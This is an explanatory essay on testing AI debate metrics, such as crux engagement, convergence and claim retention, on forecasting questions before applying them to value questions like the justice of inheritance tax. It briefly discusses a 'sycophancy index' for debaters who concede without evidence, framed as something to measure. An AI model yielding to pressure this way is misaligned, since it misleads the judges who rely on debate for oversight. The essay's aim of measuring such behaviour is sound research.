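# Validating Debate Metrics on Forecasting Questions and Applying Them Where No Answer Ever Comes

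## What it means to test a debate metric on questions that resolve later

AI debate is a method for checking the answers of AI systems. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, reads the exchange and decides which side to believe. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, trace the method to a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who reasoned that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers mostly grade a debate by whether the judge reaches the right answer, which requires someone to know that answer. When nobody does, they need measures taken from the debate itself, and it is an open question whether those measures indicate that the judge is right. One way to find out is to hold debates about future events, wait for the outcomes, and see whether the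 debates that scored well also led to better forecasts.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of forecasting ability, gives "Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election?" as an example of a forecasting question. Well-informed people disagree about the answer now, but they will all know it soon after the vote in November 2028. They also disagree about whether it is just to tax inheritances, and there is no date when the answer to that question will be known.

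Suppose two AI systems debate the election. The first starts by giving the Democrat a probability of 0.65, and the second starts at 0.40. The first system believes that voters will punish the party in the White House for high prices, and without that belief its estimate would drop to about 0.5. The belief is a crux, a point on which a person's or system's view of the main question depends. An observer can check whether the second system addressed that point with reasons (crux engagement). If the two sides finish at 0.58 and 0.47, the observer can also record that the gap between them shrank from 0.25 to 0.11 (convergence). Finally, the observer can count how many of its own claims each side still maintained after the other had replied (claim retention).

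All of this also works for a debate about the inheritance tax. One side may argue that the tax is unjust because owning something includes the right to give it away, and researchers can check whether the other side answers that argument. Both sides can also rate their agreement with the tax from 0 to 100 and change their ratings as the debate goes on. The resulting numbers are process metrics, which researchers compute from how a debate runs, without using the correct answer. Others include the *Martingale Score* (2025), which measures how well a model's starting belief predicts its later changes of mind.

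The two debates differ only after they end. The election is a resolvable question, meaning that a stated criterion will settle it at a later date. Researchers can then calculate how far each final probability was from the outcome. Whether the tax is just is a never-resolving question. No later event will settle it, so researchers will only ever have the process metrics.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower is better. Suppose the judge reads the election debate and gives a Democratic win a probability of 0.7. The score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if a Democrat wins and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if not. Answering 0.5 always scores 0.25, so the forecast of 0.7 is better by 0.16 if a Democrat wins and worse by 0.24 if not. On average,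 it beats 0.5 only if the true chance is above 60%. For scale, *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) reports that prices on Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events, scored 0.116 across its questions, while the best language model tested scored 0.195.

The main alternative is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. For the 0.7 forecast, it is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, if the Democrat wins, and −ln 0.3, or about 1.20, if not. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who says 0.99 and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98, twice the 0.49 for a wrong forecast of 0.7, but a log loss of 4.61, nearly four times the 1.20 for that forecast. If the forecaster was completely certain and wrong, the log loss is infinite.

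Both scores are strictly proper, meaning forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes 0.7 and says 0.7 can expect a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 0.9 or 0.5 instead worsens the expected score to 0.25.

The accuracy gain, which is the improvement in the score from before the debate to after it, is usually what matters for a debate. Luck has a large effect on this gain. Suppose the judge's probability that the Democrat will win moves from 0.6 to 0.7, and 0.7 is exactly right. The Brier score improves by 0.07 if the Democrat wins and gets worse by 0.13 if the Democrat loses, for an expected gain of 0.01. So a debate that brought the judge to the correct probability will look harmful three times in ten, and its expected benefit is small compared with the change in score from either outcome. Nobody can tell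 from a single election whether a debate was good, so a study needs a great many questions.

### Two claims

The proposal is to validate the metric on forecasting questions, then use it on questions that never resolve. It contains two claims that need different kinds of support.

The first claim is that the metric predicts accuracy on questions that resolve. For example, debates with more crux engagement should produce larger accuracy gains than debates with less. This is a claim about criterion validity, the psychologists' term for how well a measure predicts an independent outcome that people care about. A hiring test has criterion validity to the extent that high scorers turn out to be good at the job. The second claim is that a metric's success on questions that resolve shows that it also indicates good reasoning on questions that never resolve.

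Researchers can test the first claim directly by computing the metric when the debate ends, waiting for the question to resolve, scoring the forecasts, and checking whether the metric correlates with the scores. The metric may well fail this test, because many sensible-sounding measures have no obvious connection to accuracy. For example, *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026) defines argument diversity by how few words the debaters' arguments share, and warns that greater diversity does not necessarily come with better performance.

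The second claim can't be tested this way, because researchers have no independent record of how good the reasoning was in each debate about the inheritance tax. They use substitutes instead. In *The Confident Liar* (2026), a separate language model grades the debaters' reasoning against a rubric, because open-ended arguments have no reference answer to compare with. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) presents a debate system for subjects without any ground truth, and evaluates it by varying its settings and checking that its behaviour changes as intended. Other researchers use reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. But a grade is also a judgement that needs validating, and a system can respond to all of its settings as intended and still reason badly. Agreement among skilled people is some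 evidence, but skilled people have sometimes agreed on terrible answers to questions of justice.

So the second claim has to rest on an argument: the metric predicted accuracy on resolvable questions, and the best explanation is that it picks up good reasoning; good reasoning about justice is enough like good reasoning about elections, so the metric picks it up there too. This argument requires transfer, meaning that a metric that predicts accuracy on one kind of question remains a sign of good reasoning on another.

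The step about the best explanation is probably the weakest, because a metric can pass the first test for reasons that don't carry over to questions that never resolve. Capable models tend to be better at everything. Dai and colleagues asked eight models to name the sub-questions whose answers would most change the odds of an event, and the quality of those sub-questions correlated at 0.90 with a general index of the models' capability. A metric could therefore predict accuracy across models just by separating strong models from weak ones, which would be little help in comparing two debates by the same model about inheritance. Crux engagement may also help on election questions because it leads debaters to check facts, such as the latest polls. If so, the benefit might vanish on a question where the cruxes are principles and there is nothing to look up.

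A failure on the first test would also be informative, but it would not refute the second claim outright. Forecasts might depend so heavily on facts that good argument hardly improves them, while questions of justice depend on it a great deal. But anyone who says this after the metric has failed is asking others to trust a measure that hasn't been shown to work on any kind of question.

### Why forecasts and not quizzes

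Researchers have mostly tested debate on questions with known answers. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a common set-up in which the debaters have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge has not. The judge must answer a question about the story using only the debate and some verified quotations. Jiang and colleagues used expert-level multiple-choice questions instead, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used fact-checked claims about COVID-19 and climate change.

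Quizzes have the advantage that the answer is available at once and luck plays no part in whether it is correct. They also allow a first look at criterion validity. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) measures persuasiveness by how often judges approve of a debater, which requires no correct answers. It then compares this measure with the truth on reading questions and finds that debates with more persuasive models lead to more truthful answers.

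In a quiz debate, at least one debater often already knows the answer. In the story set-up, both debaters can read the text, and one of them must defend something false. Jiang and colleagues tested only questions that exactly one of the two models had initially answered correctly. A process metric can therefore pass by detecting prior knowledge of the answer. A debater that knows the correct answer can easily defend its claims when they are attacked, so claim retention would predict the truth, but this would be very little evidence that it does so in debates where neither side knows the answer.

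Nobody knows the answer to a forecasting question at the time of the debate, provided that the researchers prevent leakage, meaning any route by which a model learns the outcome it is supposed to forecast. ForecastBench, for instance, accepts only questions with no known answer at the time of the forecast. The evidence is also more mixed than quiz evidence usually is. Even the Polymarket prices, with money behind them, were far from a perfect score of zero. Such evidence calls for a probability somewhere in the middle, so each side will usually have some good points and ought to concede others. Reasonable people also disagree about forecasts, which they rarely do about a chemistry problem once someone has shown them the solution. In these respects a debate about the next election resembles a debate about a tax more than a quiz does, so a metric that passes on elections has passed under conditions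 closer to those of its eventual use. However, researchers have to wait months or years for the outcomes, which are also very noisy.

Policy questions sit somewhere between forecasts and pure questions of value.

| Kind of question | Example | Who holds the answer during the debate | What arrives later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | What happens in this story? | The person who set it, and often a debater | Nothing new, as the answer exists already |
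| Forecasting | Will a Democrat win in 2028? | Nobody | One outcome, by a known date |
| Policy | Should the government raise the inheritance tax? | Nobody | Some consequences of the option it chooses, none of the option it rejects |
| Value | Is it just to tax inheritances? | Nobody, if there is an answer at all | Nothing |

Parts of a policy question resolve. If the government raises the tax, people will find out how much revenue came in. The World Economic Forum's *This is how to settle public debates* (2016) recommends breaking large public disputes into clusters of small, precise questions, and mentions a test of this kind on the argument between hawks and doves over the Iran nuclear deal. But nobody will observe what would have happened under the policy the government rejected, and revenue data can't settle how a voter should weigh a parent's freedom to give against a fairer start for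 other people's children. Some other questions can be resolved in principle, but the answer comes too late to be useful. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) raises this problem for catastrophes that could end humanity, where feedback on accuracy is slow and good stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

### What nobody has tested yet

As of early October 2026, no published study appears to have scored debates on forecasting questions for crux engagement and then compared the scores with the outcomes, so even the first claim is a conjecture for this metric.

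Several studies come close to this test. Dai and colleagues tested cruxes against real events, but each crux was a single question from a single model, with no opponent to engage with it. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, extracted cruxes from forecasts that a model made before the events resolved. They found that models mostly cannot name their own cruxes in advance, and say that it would take a study with human participants to learn whether the cruxes help people forecast better. Jiang and colleagues built a protocol around cruxes, in which two systems look for the source of their disagreement and may change sides. Judges reached 62.1% accuracy with it, against 49.2% with ordinary debate. This result compares two protocols on quiz questions, but doesn't show whether, within either protocol, debates with more crux engagement were more accurate.

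The same gap appears in work that does use forecasts. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of organising a group of models on 375 prediction-market questions, and *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested whether deliberation improves models' forecasts. Both scored the set-ups by forecast accuracy, and neither validated a measure of how the discussion went.

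The most encouraging evidence for the first claim comes from written explanations. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) used a language model to score sixty reasoning patterns in more than 55,000 explanations attached to tournament forecasts. The combined score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts, so it explains less than 4% of the variation. This signal is modest, but it comes from the written reasoning, without using the outcome. However, each explanation was one forecaster's case for one number, while crux engagement concerns what happens when someone on the other side answers.

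## Turning crux engagement, convergence and claim retention into numbers

To score whether two debaters answered each other's cruxes, a researcher first needs a list of the cruxes. The researcher can find them by giving each debater a specific sub-question and asking how probable the main event would be if the answer were yes, and how probable if it were no. If the two probabilities are far apart, the debater's view depends on that sub-question. The transcript alone is a poor guide to the cruxes, because debaters may spend most of their time on whatever is easiest to argue about. Asking a model to name its crux is not much better, since Reber and colleagues found that models mostly cannot do this in advance.

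The election debate has two sides, A and B. A believes that high prices will cost the president's party votes. The researcher could turn this belief into a checkable sub-question: will most voters say, in the last national polls before the vote, that high prices are a reason to vote against the president's party? The debaters might reply as follows.

| | Debater A | Debater B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a Democrat wins | 0.65 | 0.40 |
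| Probability that the answer to the sub-question is yes | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Probability that a Democrat wins, if yes | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Probability that a Democrat wins, if no | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Each debater's overall probability must equal the average of its two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely it thinks each answer is. A's numbers meet this requirement, since 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.65. The researcher can ask for all four numbers and send back any inconsistent set, or ask for three and calculate the fourth. It is best to collect them privately, before telling the debaters which side to argue, because a debater that has been assigned a side may understate whatever would change its mind.

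### Value of information and value of discrimination

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, use two measures to rank sub-questions. Value of information is how much a person expects the answer to a sub-question to change their view of the main question. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, build it from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another:

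KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the improvement in log loss that someone who now believes p expects from having given up q. If U is the main event and C is a yes to the sub-question, then:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C)‖P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C)‖P(U))

For debater A, a yes answer moves the probability from 0.65 to 0.70, a divergence of 0.0056, and a no answer moves it to 0.50, a divergence of 0.0472. The value of information is 0.75 × 0.0056 + 0.25 × 0.0472 = 0.016. For debater B, the same calculation gives 0.25 × 0.1838 + 0.75 × 0.0216 = 0.062. So the answer matters almost four times as much to B, even though A raised the subject.

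Weighting by probability matters because an event that would completely overturn someone's view has little value of information if they think it has a one in a million chance of happening.

The value of information is highest when someone learns the answer to the main question itself. This maximum equals the entropy of their current belief, −P(U) ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) ln(1 − P(U)), which is 0.647 for A and 0.673 for B. The sub-question's value is therefore 2.5% of the maximum for A and 9.2% for B. We can use these percentages to compare people who are nearly certain with people who are not. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1%, and who would raise it to 3.37% if an event with a 20% chance happened and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't. The value of information is only about 0.005, a third of A's, but it is about 9% of the sceptic's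 maximum.

Value of discrimination is how much the answer should narrow the disagreement between two people. Rosenberg and colleagues measure the current disagreement by what each person would gain, in log score, by switching to the other's view if the other is right. The sum of the two gains is D = KL(a‖b) + KL(b‖a), and value of discrimination is the expected fall in D:

VOD = D now − [P(C) × D if yes + P(not C) × D if no]

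For A and B, D is now 0.256. If the answer is yes, both go to 0.70 and D is zero. If it is no, they go to 0.50 and 0.30, and D is 0.169. They disagree about how likely a yes is, so Rosenberg and colleagues take the geometric mean of their odds. A's odds are 3 to 1 and B's are 1 to 3, which average to even odds, or 0.5. The value of discrimination is therefore 0.256 − 0.5 × 0.169, or about 0.17, which is 67% of the disagreement. (The worked example in *Roots of Disagreement* matches logarithms to base 10, which make all these values smaller by a factor of 2.3 but leave the percentages alone.)

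Real cruxes are rarely this good. The best crux from the Institute's adversarial collaboration on AI risk would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

A question can easily have a high value of information but a low value of discrimination. If A and B agree on how likely a recession is, and agree that it would greatly help the Democrat, the recession question has a high value of information for both, but they have nothing to argue about. Value of discrimination can also be negative. Suppose A thinks high turnout would help the Democrat and B thinks it would hurt. News of high turnout would then push their forecasts further apart. The turnout question is still worth raising in a debate, because it reveals that the two sides interpret the same fact in opposite ways.

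Rosenberg and colleagues also calculate how much one side expects the other to learn, by combining the first side's probability of a yes with the second's updates. A thinks a yes is likely, and a yes would move B a long way, so A expects B to learn 0.143 from the poll, more than twice the 0.062 that B expects to learn. B likewise expects A to learn more than A expects to. When these differences are large, each side thinks the other will be surprised, and debate is presumably most useful in those cases.

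### The conditional-trees study

These formulas can only rank sub-questions that somebody has already thought of. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to generate sub-questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) for about an hour each. The main question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewees named events that they considered at least 10% likely and that would greatly change their estimate. They could win $1,000 if one of their ideas proved to be among the most valuable. A team of question writers turned the ideas into 75 questions with explicit resolution criteria. The interviewers asked how much each event would change the estimate but not how likely the event was. They later regretted this, because calculating value of information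 requires that probability.

Eight superforecasters rated all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. The researchers kept 13, mostly for their scores in this quick round, and asked the same people to spend about 20 minutes on each. The panel also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Among those resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. The best interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffectual, scored 6.3% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

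The factor of nine is only a rough figure, because each question had just seven or eight answers and one person can decide an average. McCaslin and colleagues report that many of the questions that did well owed much of their score to a single strongly positive opinion. Every question also had at least one rater who learned little or nothing from it. All eight raters put the risk of extinction below 1%, so the results may not hold for people who are more worried. The comparison also favours the interview questions. Most of them had already been selected using ratings from the same eight people, whereas users of forecasting sites choose questions for their interest rather than their bearing on extinction.

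The study is decent evidence that asking people what would change their minds turns up better cruxes than picking popular topics. It is much weaker evidence about which particular question is best. Rosenberg and colleagues, who had eleven people in each camp, randomly resampled their panel many times and found that much of the sceptics' ranking was noise. Neither study shows that people would update as they say they would. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this when the questions start to resolve in 2030.

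One of their failures is particularly relevant to AI debates. To save the experts' time, they asked five colleagues who knew the experts' views well to pick the most informative questions on the experts' behalf. When the experts rated the questions themselves, they did not find the chosen ones more informative than the others. A language model that guesses each side's cruxes from a transcript is in much the same position as those colleagues. Asking the debaters themselves seems safer, and asking an AI system about hundreds of sub-questions costs very little. But running one model eight times is not equivalent to asking a panel of eight, since all the answers share the model's blind spots.

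### An illustrative crux-engagement score

Crux engagement has no standard scoring method, so this one is only an illustration. Suppose the researcher settles on three cruxes. The question about prices captures 5.9% of the maximum value of information, averaged over A and B. Say a question about the Republican nominee's popularity captures 3.5% and one about turnout captures 2.3%. Dividing each figure by the sum of the three gives weights of about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

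An annotator then reads the transcript and marks whether each side answered each crux. A side answers a crux by giving a reason that bears on the sub-question or on its connection to the main event. "Wages have risen faster than prices for two years, so fewer voters feel poorer" counts as an answer, whether or not it is true, but "Prices won't decide this election" does not, because it gives no reason. The score is the total weight of the cruxes that both sides answered. If both sides answer on prices and turnout but neither mentions the nominee, the score is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

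The researcher has to decide how much credit to give when only one side answers, such as none or half.

| What happens | No credit for one side | Half credit | A's own score | B's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer on prices and turnout | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Both answer on turnout, only A on prices | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| A answers on prices and turnout, B on nothing | 0 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0 |

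Giving no credit when only one side engages is closer to the idea of engagement, which requires both sides. However, that debate then gets the same zero as one where neither side engages. Reporting each side's score separately preserves the difference. Whatever the rule, the researcher should fix it before seeing any outcomes, to avoid choosing the one that gives the best result.

The annotator has to read the reasons because the probabilities show only the net effect. When the Forecasting Research Institute summarised the conditional-trees study on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader was surprised that the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely after a "warning shot", a harmful but survivable AI incident, as without one. Such an incident would be evidence that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting. Two debaters could give the same conditional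 probabilities for different reasons, and still have a lot to discuss.

Two other problems are harder to fix. The first is that cruxes overlap. A question about inflation and a question about anger over prices would each get a high weight, even though a debater who answered one would mostly have answered the other. McCaslin and colleagues dealt with this by taking four top questions and asking for forecasts under all sixteen combinations of yes and no, which is laborious for people but not for models. The second is that the cruxes may cover only a small part of the uncertainty. If the three election cruxes neither overlap nor interact, together they capture about 12% of the maximum. A debate could score a perfect 1.0 and still leave most of the uncertainty unaddressed, so the total is worth reporting alongside the score.

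### Published measures of engagement and convergence

*The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* uses a much simpler measure of engagement, the peer-reference rate. This is the share of turns in which a debater mentions another debater by name and also uses one of four words: agree, disagree, challenge or support. A short program can count it and get the same number every time. But the rate includes a turn that says only "I disagree with Agent B" and misses a careful rebuttal that names nobody. It also depends on the rules of the debate. In the study, three language models discussed the effect of world events on inflation. The rate was 0.064 higher when models could read what the others had just written than when they saw only the previous round and a judge silenced the lowest-ranked model. Some of that difference just reflects who had the opportunity to refer to whom.

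The same study calculates argument diversity for a pair of responses by dividing the number of distinct words they share by the number of distinct words in the two together, and subtracting the result from one. If one response has 40 distinct words, the other has 50, and they share 18, there are 72 distinct words in total and the diversity is 1 − 18/72 = 0.75. With more than two debaters, the study averages this over all pairs. Diversity was highest when the models answered without seeing each other's responses. Debaters who address the same crux need the same words, so this result is expected, and better engagement could easily lower the diversity score.

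For convergence, the study uses consensus formation, the relative fall in the variance of the debaters' forecasts:

CF = 1 − (variance in the last round / variance in the first round)

In the election debate, the gap between A and B shrank from 0.25 to 0.11, a fall of 56%. For two debaters the variance is proportional to the square of the gap, so consensus formation is 1 − (0.11/0.25)² = 0.81. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees "81% convergence" will imagine more agreement than there is. The formula also replaces negative values with zero, so a debate that drives the sides apart gets the same score as one that changes nothing. Debaters who agree at both the start and the end get a perfect score. The protocol that silenced the lowest-ranked model had the highest consensus formation. Part of this may be an artifact of the setup, since there were only two rounds and the silenced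 model was missing from the second.

These formulas need numerical forecasts. For debates without them, *The Social Laboratory* (Reza, 2025) measures how similar the sides' final statements are. A language model converts each statement into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Reza ran 362 debates between two copies of a small model on topics from Change My View, an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. The average similarity of the final stances was 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven.

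Reza takes this as a strong tendency towards consensus, but it is unclear what 0.88 means. Two statements about the same tax will share most of their words and subject matter even if one is for it and the other against. In a debate about film critics that Reza presents as a breakdown of consensus, similarity fell only from 0.793 to 0.770. Debates between two deliberately contrarian models did produce scores between 0.3 and 0.7, so the measure does respond to some difference between debates. But Reza doesn't report how it scores pairs of statements that people have labelled as agreeing or opposed, which a researcher would want to know before relying on it.

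None of these measures distinguishes a debater who learned something from one who gave in. Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, propose the warranted convergence ratio for this purpose. Like the Martingale Score, it looks at how beliefs moved and ignores where they ended up. It is the share of all movement in belief that happened on turns when a debater introduced new evidence:

WCR = (movement on turns with new evidence) / (movement on all turns)

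Suppose the judge of the election debate moves from 0.60 to 0.66 after A cites a poll, then to 0.63 after B repeats an earlier point, then to 0.70 after A cites figures on wages. The movements are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.07. Only the first and third follow new evidence, so the ratio is (0.06 + 0.07)/0.16 = 0.81. Chang and Chang call the remaining 0.19 a sycophancy index, a measure of concession without evidence.

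The idea is appealing, but they have not tested it, and the formula has gaps. If a turn introduces any new evidence, all of the judge's movement on that turn counts as justified, even if the evidence is trivial or points the other way. A debater who shows that the other side's argument contradicts itself gives the judge an excellent reason to change their mind, but because this introduces no new evidence, the change would count as sycophancy. On a question like whether inheritance tax is just, most of the available arguments may be of this kind.

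Chang and Chang also propose tests that require running the debate again. One is to change things that shouldn't matter, such as the speaking order, and record how often the verdict stays the same. Another is to remove evidence from the record and ask for a new verdict, which should change if the evidence was decisive and stay the same if the removed turns were only rhetoric. These tests take more work than reading a transcript once, but they are harder to pass with fluent writing alone.

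### Claim retention

If A makes ten claims and still stands by six of them after B has replied, its claim retention is 0.6. The annotator needs rules for claims that A weakens from "will" to "may" and for claims that A never mentions again. Counting unmentioned claims as retained inflates the scores of debaters that change the subject.

Unlike most scores, claim retention isn't inherently better when it is higher or lower. Retention near 1 may mean that the debater was right about everything, that it ignored the objections, or that there weren't any. Retention near 0 can come from a debater that drops its claims at the slightest objection, or from one that began with careless claims and honestly withdrew them. If accuracy is highest at intermediate levels of retention, a simple correlation between the two could be close to zero even though retention is informative.

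Even a mid-range retention score can describe opposite behaviours. Suppose B raises serious objections to four of A's ten claims and merely contradicts the other six. If A concedes the four and keeps the six, its retention is 0.6. Its retention is also 0.6 if it keeps the four and two of the others, but drops the remaining four for no reason. Retention is therefore better calculated separately for claims that met a serious objection and claims that did not. A good debater should score low on the first measure and high on the second. This requires someone to judge which objections were serious, without knowing how the question will resolve.

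### Checking the annotator

A study with thousands of debates will need a language model to make these judgements, and researchers should compare its labels with people's before trusting them. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols* tested its judge model on only five pairs of comments, each containing one relevant and one irrelevant comment. The model preferred the relevant comment every time. The paper rightly calls this a minimal sanity test, because a model that can spot an irrelevant comment may still be unable to tell a real answer from a confident restatement.

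To check the model's labels, two or more people first label the same sample of transcripts independently, using written rules and without seeing the model's labels or the outcomes. Their level of agreement shows whether the task is well defined. If two careful readers can't agree on whether B answered A's crux, the rules need work, and changing the model won't fix that. The labellers then settle their differences, and the researcher compares the model's labels with the agreed labels, ideally on transcripts that weren't used to write the model's instructions.

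Raw agreement is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose the people and the model each label 80 of 100 cruxes "answered", and their labels match on 80 cruxes. Two annotators who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible, which here gives (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.38.

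Taking a majority vote among several models helps less than it appears to, because their errors tend to be correlated. Chang and Chang give the effective size of a panel of n members as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between the members' errors. They intend the formula for debaters, but it fits annotators equally well. Five copies of one model with an error correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent annotators.

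The check should also cover the kind of debate where researchers eventually want to use the score, because an annotator that is good at recognising an answer about polls may be bad at recognising one about what ownership means. If a forecasting question resolved before the annotator's training data ended, that data may include the outcome and bias the annotator's ratings towards the winning side's arguments, in which case the score would no longer be a process metric.

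Reliability matters so much because random errors in a score hide whatever relationship it has with accuracy. The standard formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome measure)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in a measure that is not random error. Suppose the true correlation between crux engagement and accuracy gain is 0.30. Leaving aside noise in the outcomes, a score with a reliability of 0.5 would show a correlation of about 0.21, and the study would need about twice as many debates to detect it. With a reliability of 0.1, the correlation would be about 0.09, and almost any study would miss it. The researchers could not then tell whether crux engagement doesn't matter or whether they had failed to measure it.

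Systematic annotation errors can make a worthless score look valid. If the annotator tends to mark fluent replies as answers, and more capable models both write more fluently and forecast better, the score will correlate with accuracy even if engagement is unrelated to accuracy. Researchers can check for this by comparing the annotator's errors on more and less capable models. If it wrongly marks replies as answers more often for the more capable models, they should fix the annotator before looking at any outcomes.

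## Choosing the questions and keeping their answers hidden

### Live questions or resolved ones

The debates can be about future events, but then the researchers must wait for the outcomes. They can also be about past events, as long as the models' training data ends before those events occurred. Forecasters call this backtesting. The models answer as if on a past date, and the researchers can score the answers straight away.

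Live questions are safer because an outcome that doesn't exist yet can't leak. For this reason, Karger and colleagues release 1,000 unresolved questions every two weeks on ForecastBench. But if the debate format has a flaw, testing a fix means waiting weeks or months for new outcomes. Backtests avoid this wait by using questions that have already resolved. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) poses 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, with outcomes recorded by mid-September, so a model tested on them now can be scored at once.

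Leakage would be especially damaging in a study of debate metrics, because the debate would then test recall instead of forecasting. If one debater has seen the outcome, that alone may make claim retention, convergence and accuracy rise together.

A sensible compromise is to test the debate format and annotation rules on resolved questions and use live questions for the main result. In a backtest, the debaters, judge and annotator must not know the outcomes, so only questions that resolved after the latest training cutoff among the models are usable.

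### Leakage through training data

Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's training data as a guide for users, but they don't guarantee that the data contains nothing later. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) told a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November. The model then described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November, although it may have guessed the date from earlier news of a possible visit. The researchers recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release.

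This advice is hard to follow with new models. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models Wang and colleagues tested, has a stated cutoff of June 2026, and their questions start on 1 July 2026, so there is no gap. Without search, it was also the most accurate of their eight main models. Its Brier score of about 0.20 was only a little better than the 0.25 for always answering 0.5, and they conclude that no model appears to know the outcomes. Testing without search is a useful check, but it would only catch a model that had memorised many of the answers.

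Telling a model to ignore what it knows only partly works. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 201 questions that resolved before any of their knowledge cutoffs and 276 that resolved after all of them. The models were much more accurate on the older questions, and telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed 48% of this gap. When the models wrote out their reasoning under this instruction, about 98% of the explanations didn't mention later events. Reading the transcripts of a debate is therefore unlikely to reveal that a debater knew the answer.

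Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that comparing a model's accuracy on questions that resolved before and after its cutoff is a misleading test for leakage. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs. Four of them still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, because their background knowledge was fresher.

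Zhang and Stadie propose two better comparisons. The first looks for a sudden fall in accuracy at the model's training cutoff. Such a fall suggests leakage, because background knowledge goes out of date gradually, whereas memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff. They found one for GPT-5.5. The second compares the model with a similar one that can't have seen the outcomes. The two models need to be close in ability, since using the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo raised the estimate of leakage.

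Even faint leakage can greatly reduce a model's error. Suppose a model would forecast 0.4 without any knowledge of the outcome, and the event happens. If a vague memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.7, the squared error falls by three quarters, from 0.36 to 0.09. The reduction is largest when the outcome was a surprise, which is also when a debate has the most room to improve the forecast. A few surprising outcomes that leaked could therefore produce most of the correlation between a metric and the accuracy gain.

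### Leakage through search

Debaters who can search the web need another safeguard. Researchers often rely on search engines' date filters. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested these filters on nearly 400 resolved questions. With the filters on, Google still returned at least one page that directly revealed the answer for 41% of them, and DuckDuckGo did so for 55%.

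Some of these pages had changed since they first appeared. A missile database from 2017, for example, listed launches up to 2023. Other pages showed current headlines beside an unchanged old article, or carried the wrong date. An omission could also reveal an answer. A CNN timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which all but answered whether there would be one by 2024.

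On 93 of the questions, a model that saw only clean pages had a Brier score of 0.242, about the same as with no pages. When it saw only pages with strong hints or the answer itself, its score was 0.108. This difference is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use, because El Lahib and colleagues chose questions for which Google had returned the answer, and they removed the clean pages that would normally appear with it. But even a tenth of the difference would be more than the expected gain of 0.01 in the earlier example, where a debate moved the judge from 0.6 to a correct 0.7.

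In addition to the date filter, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a language model to check each page for information from after the cutoff date, limits other data tools to the same date, and blocks the websites that announce the outcomes.

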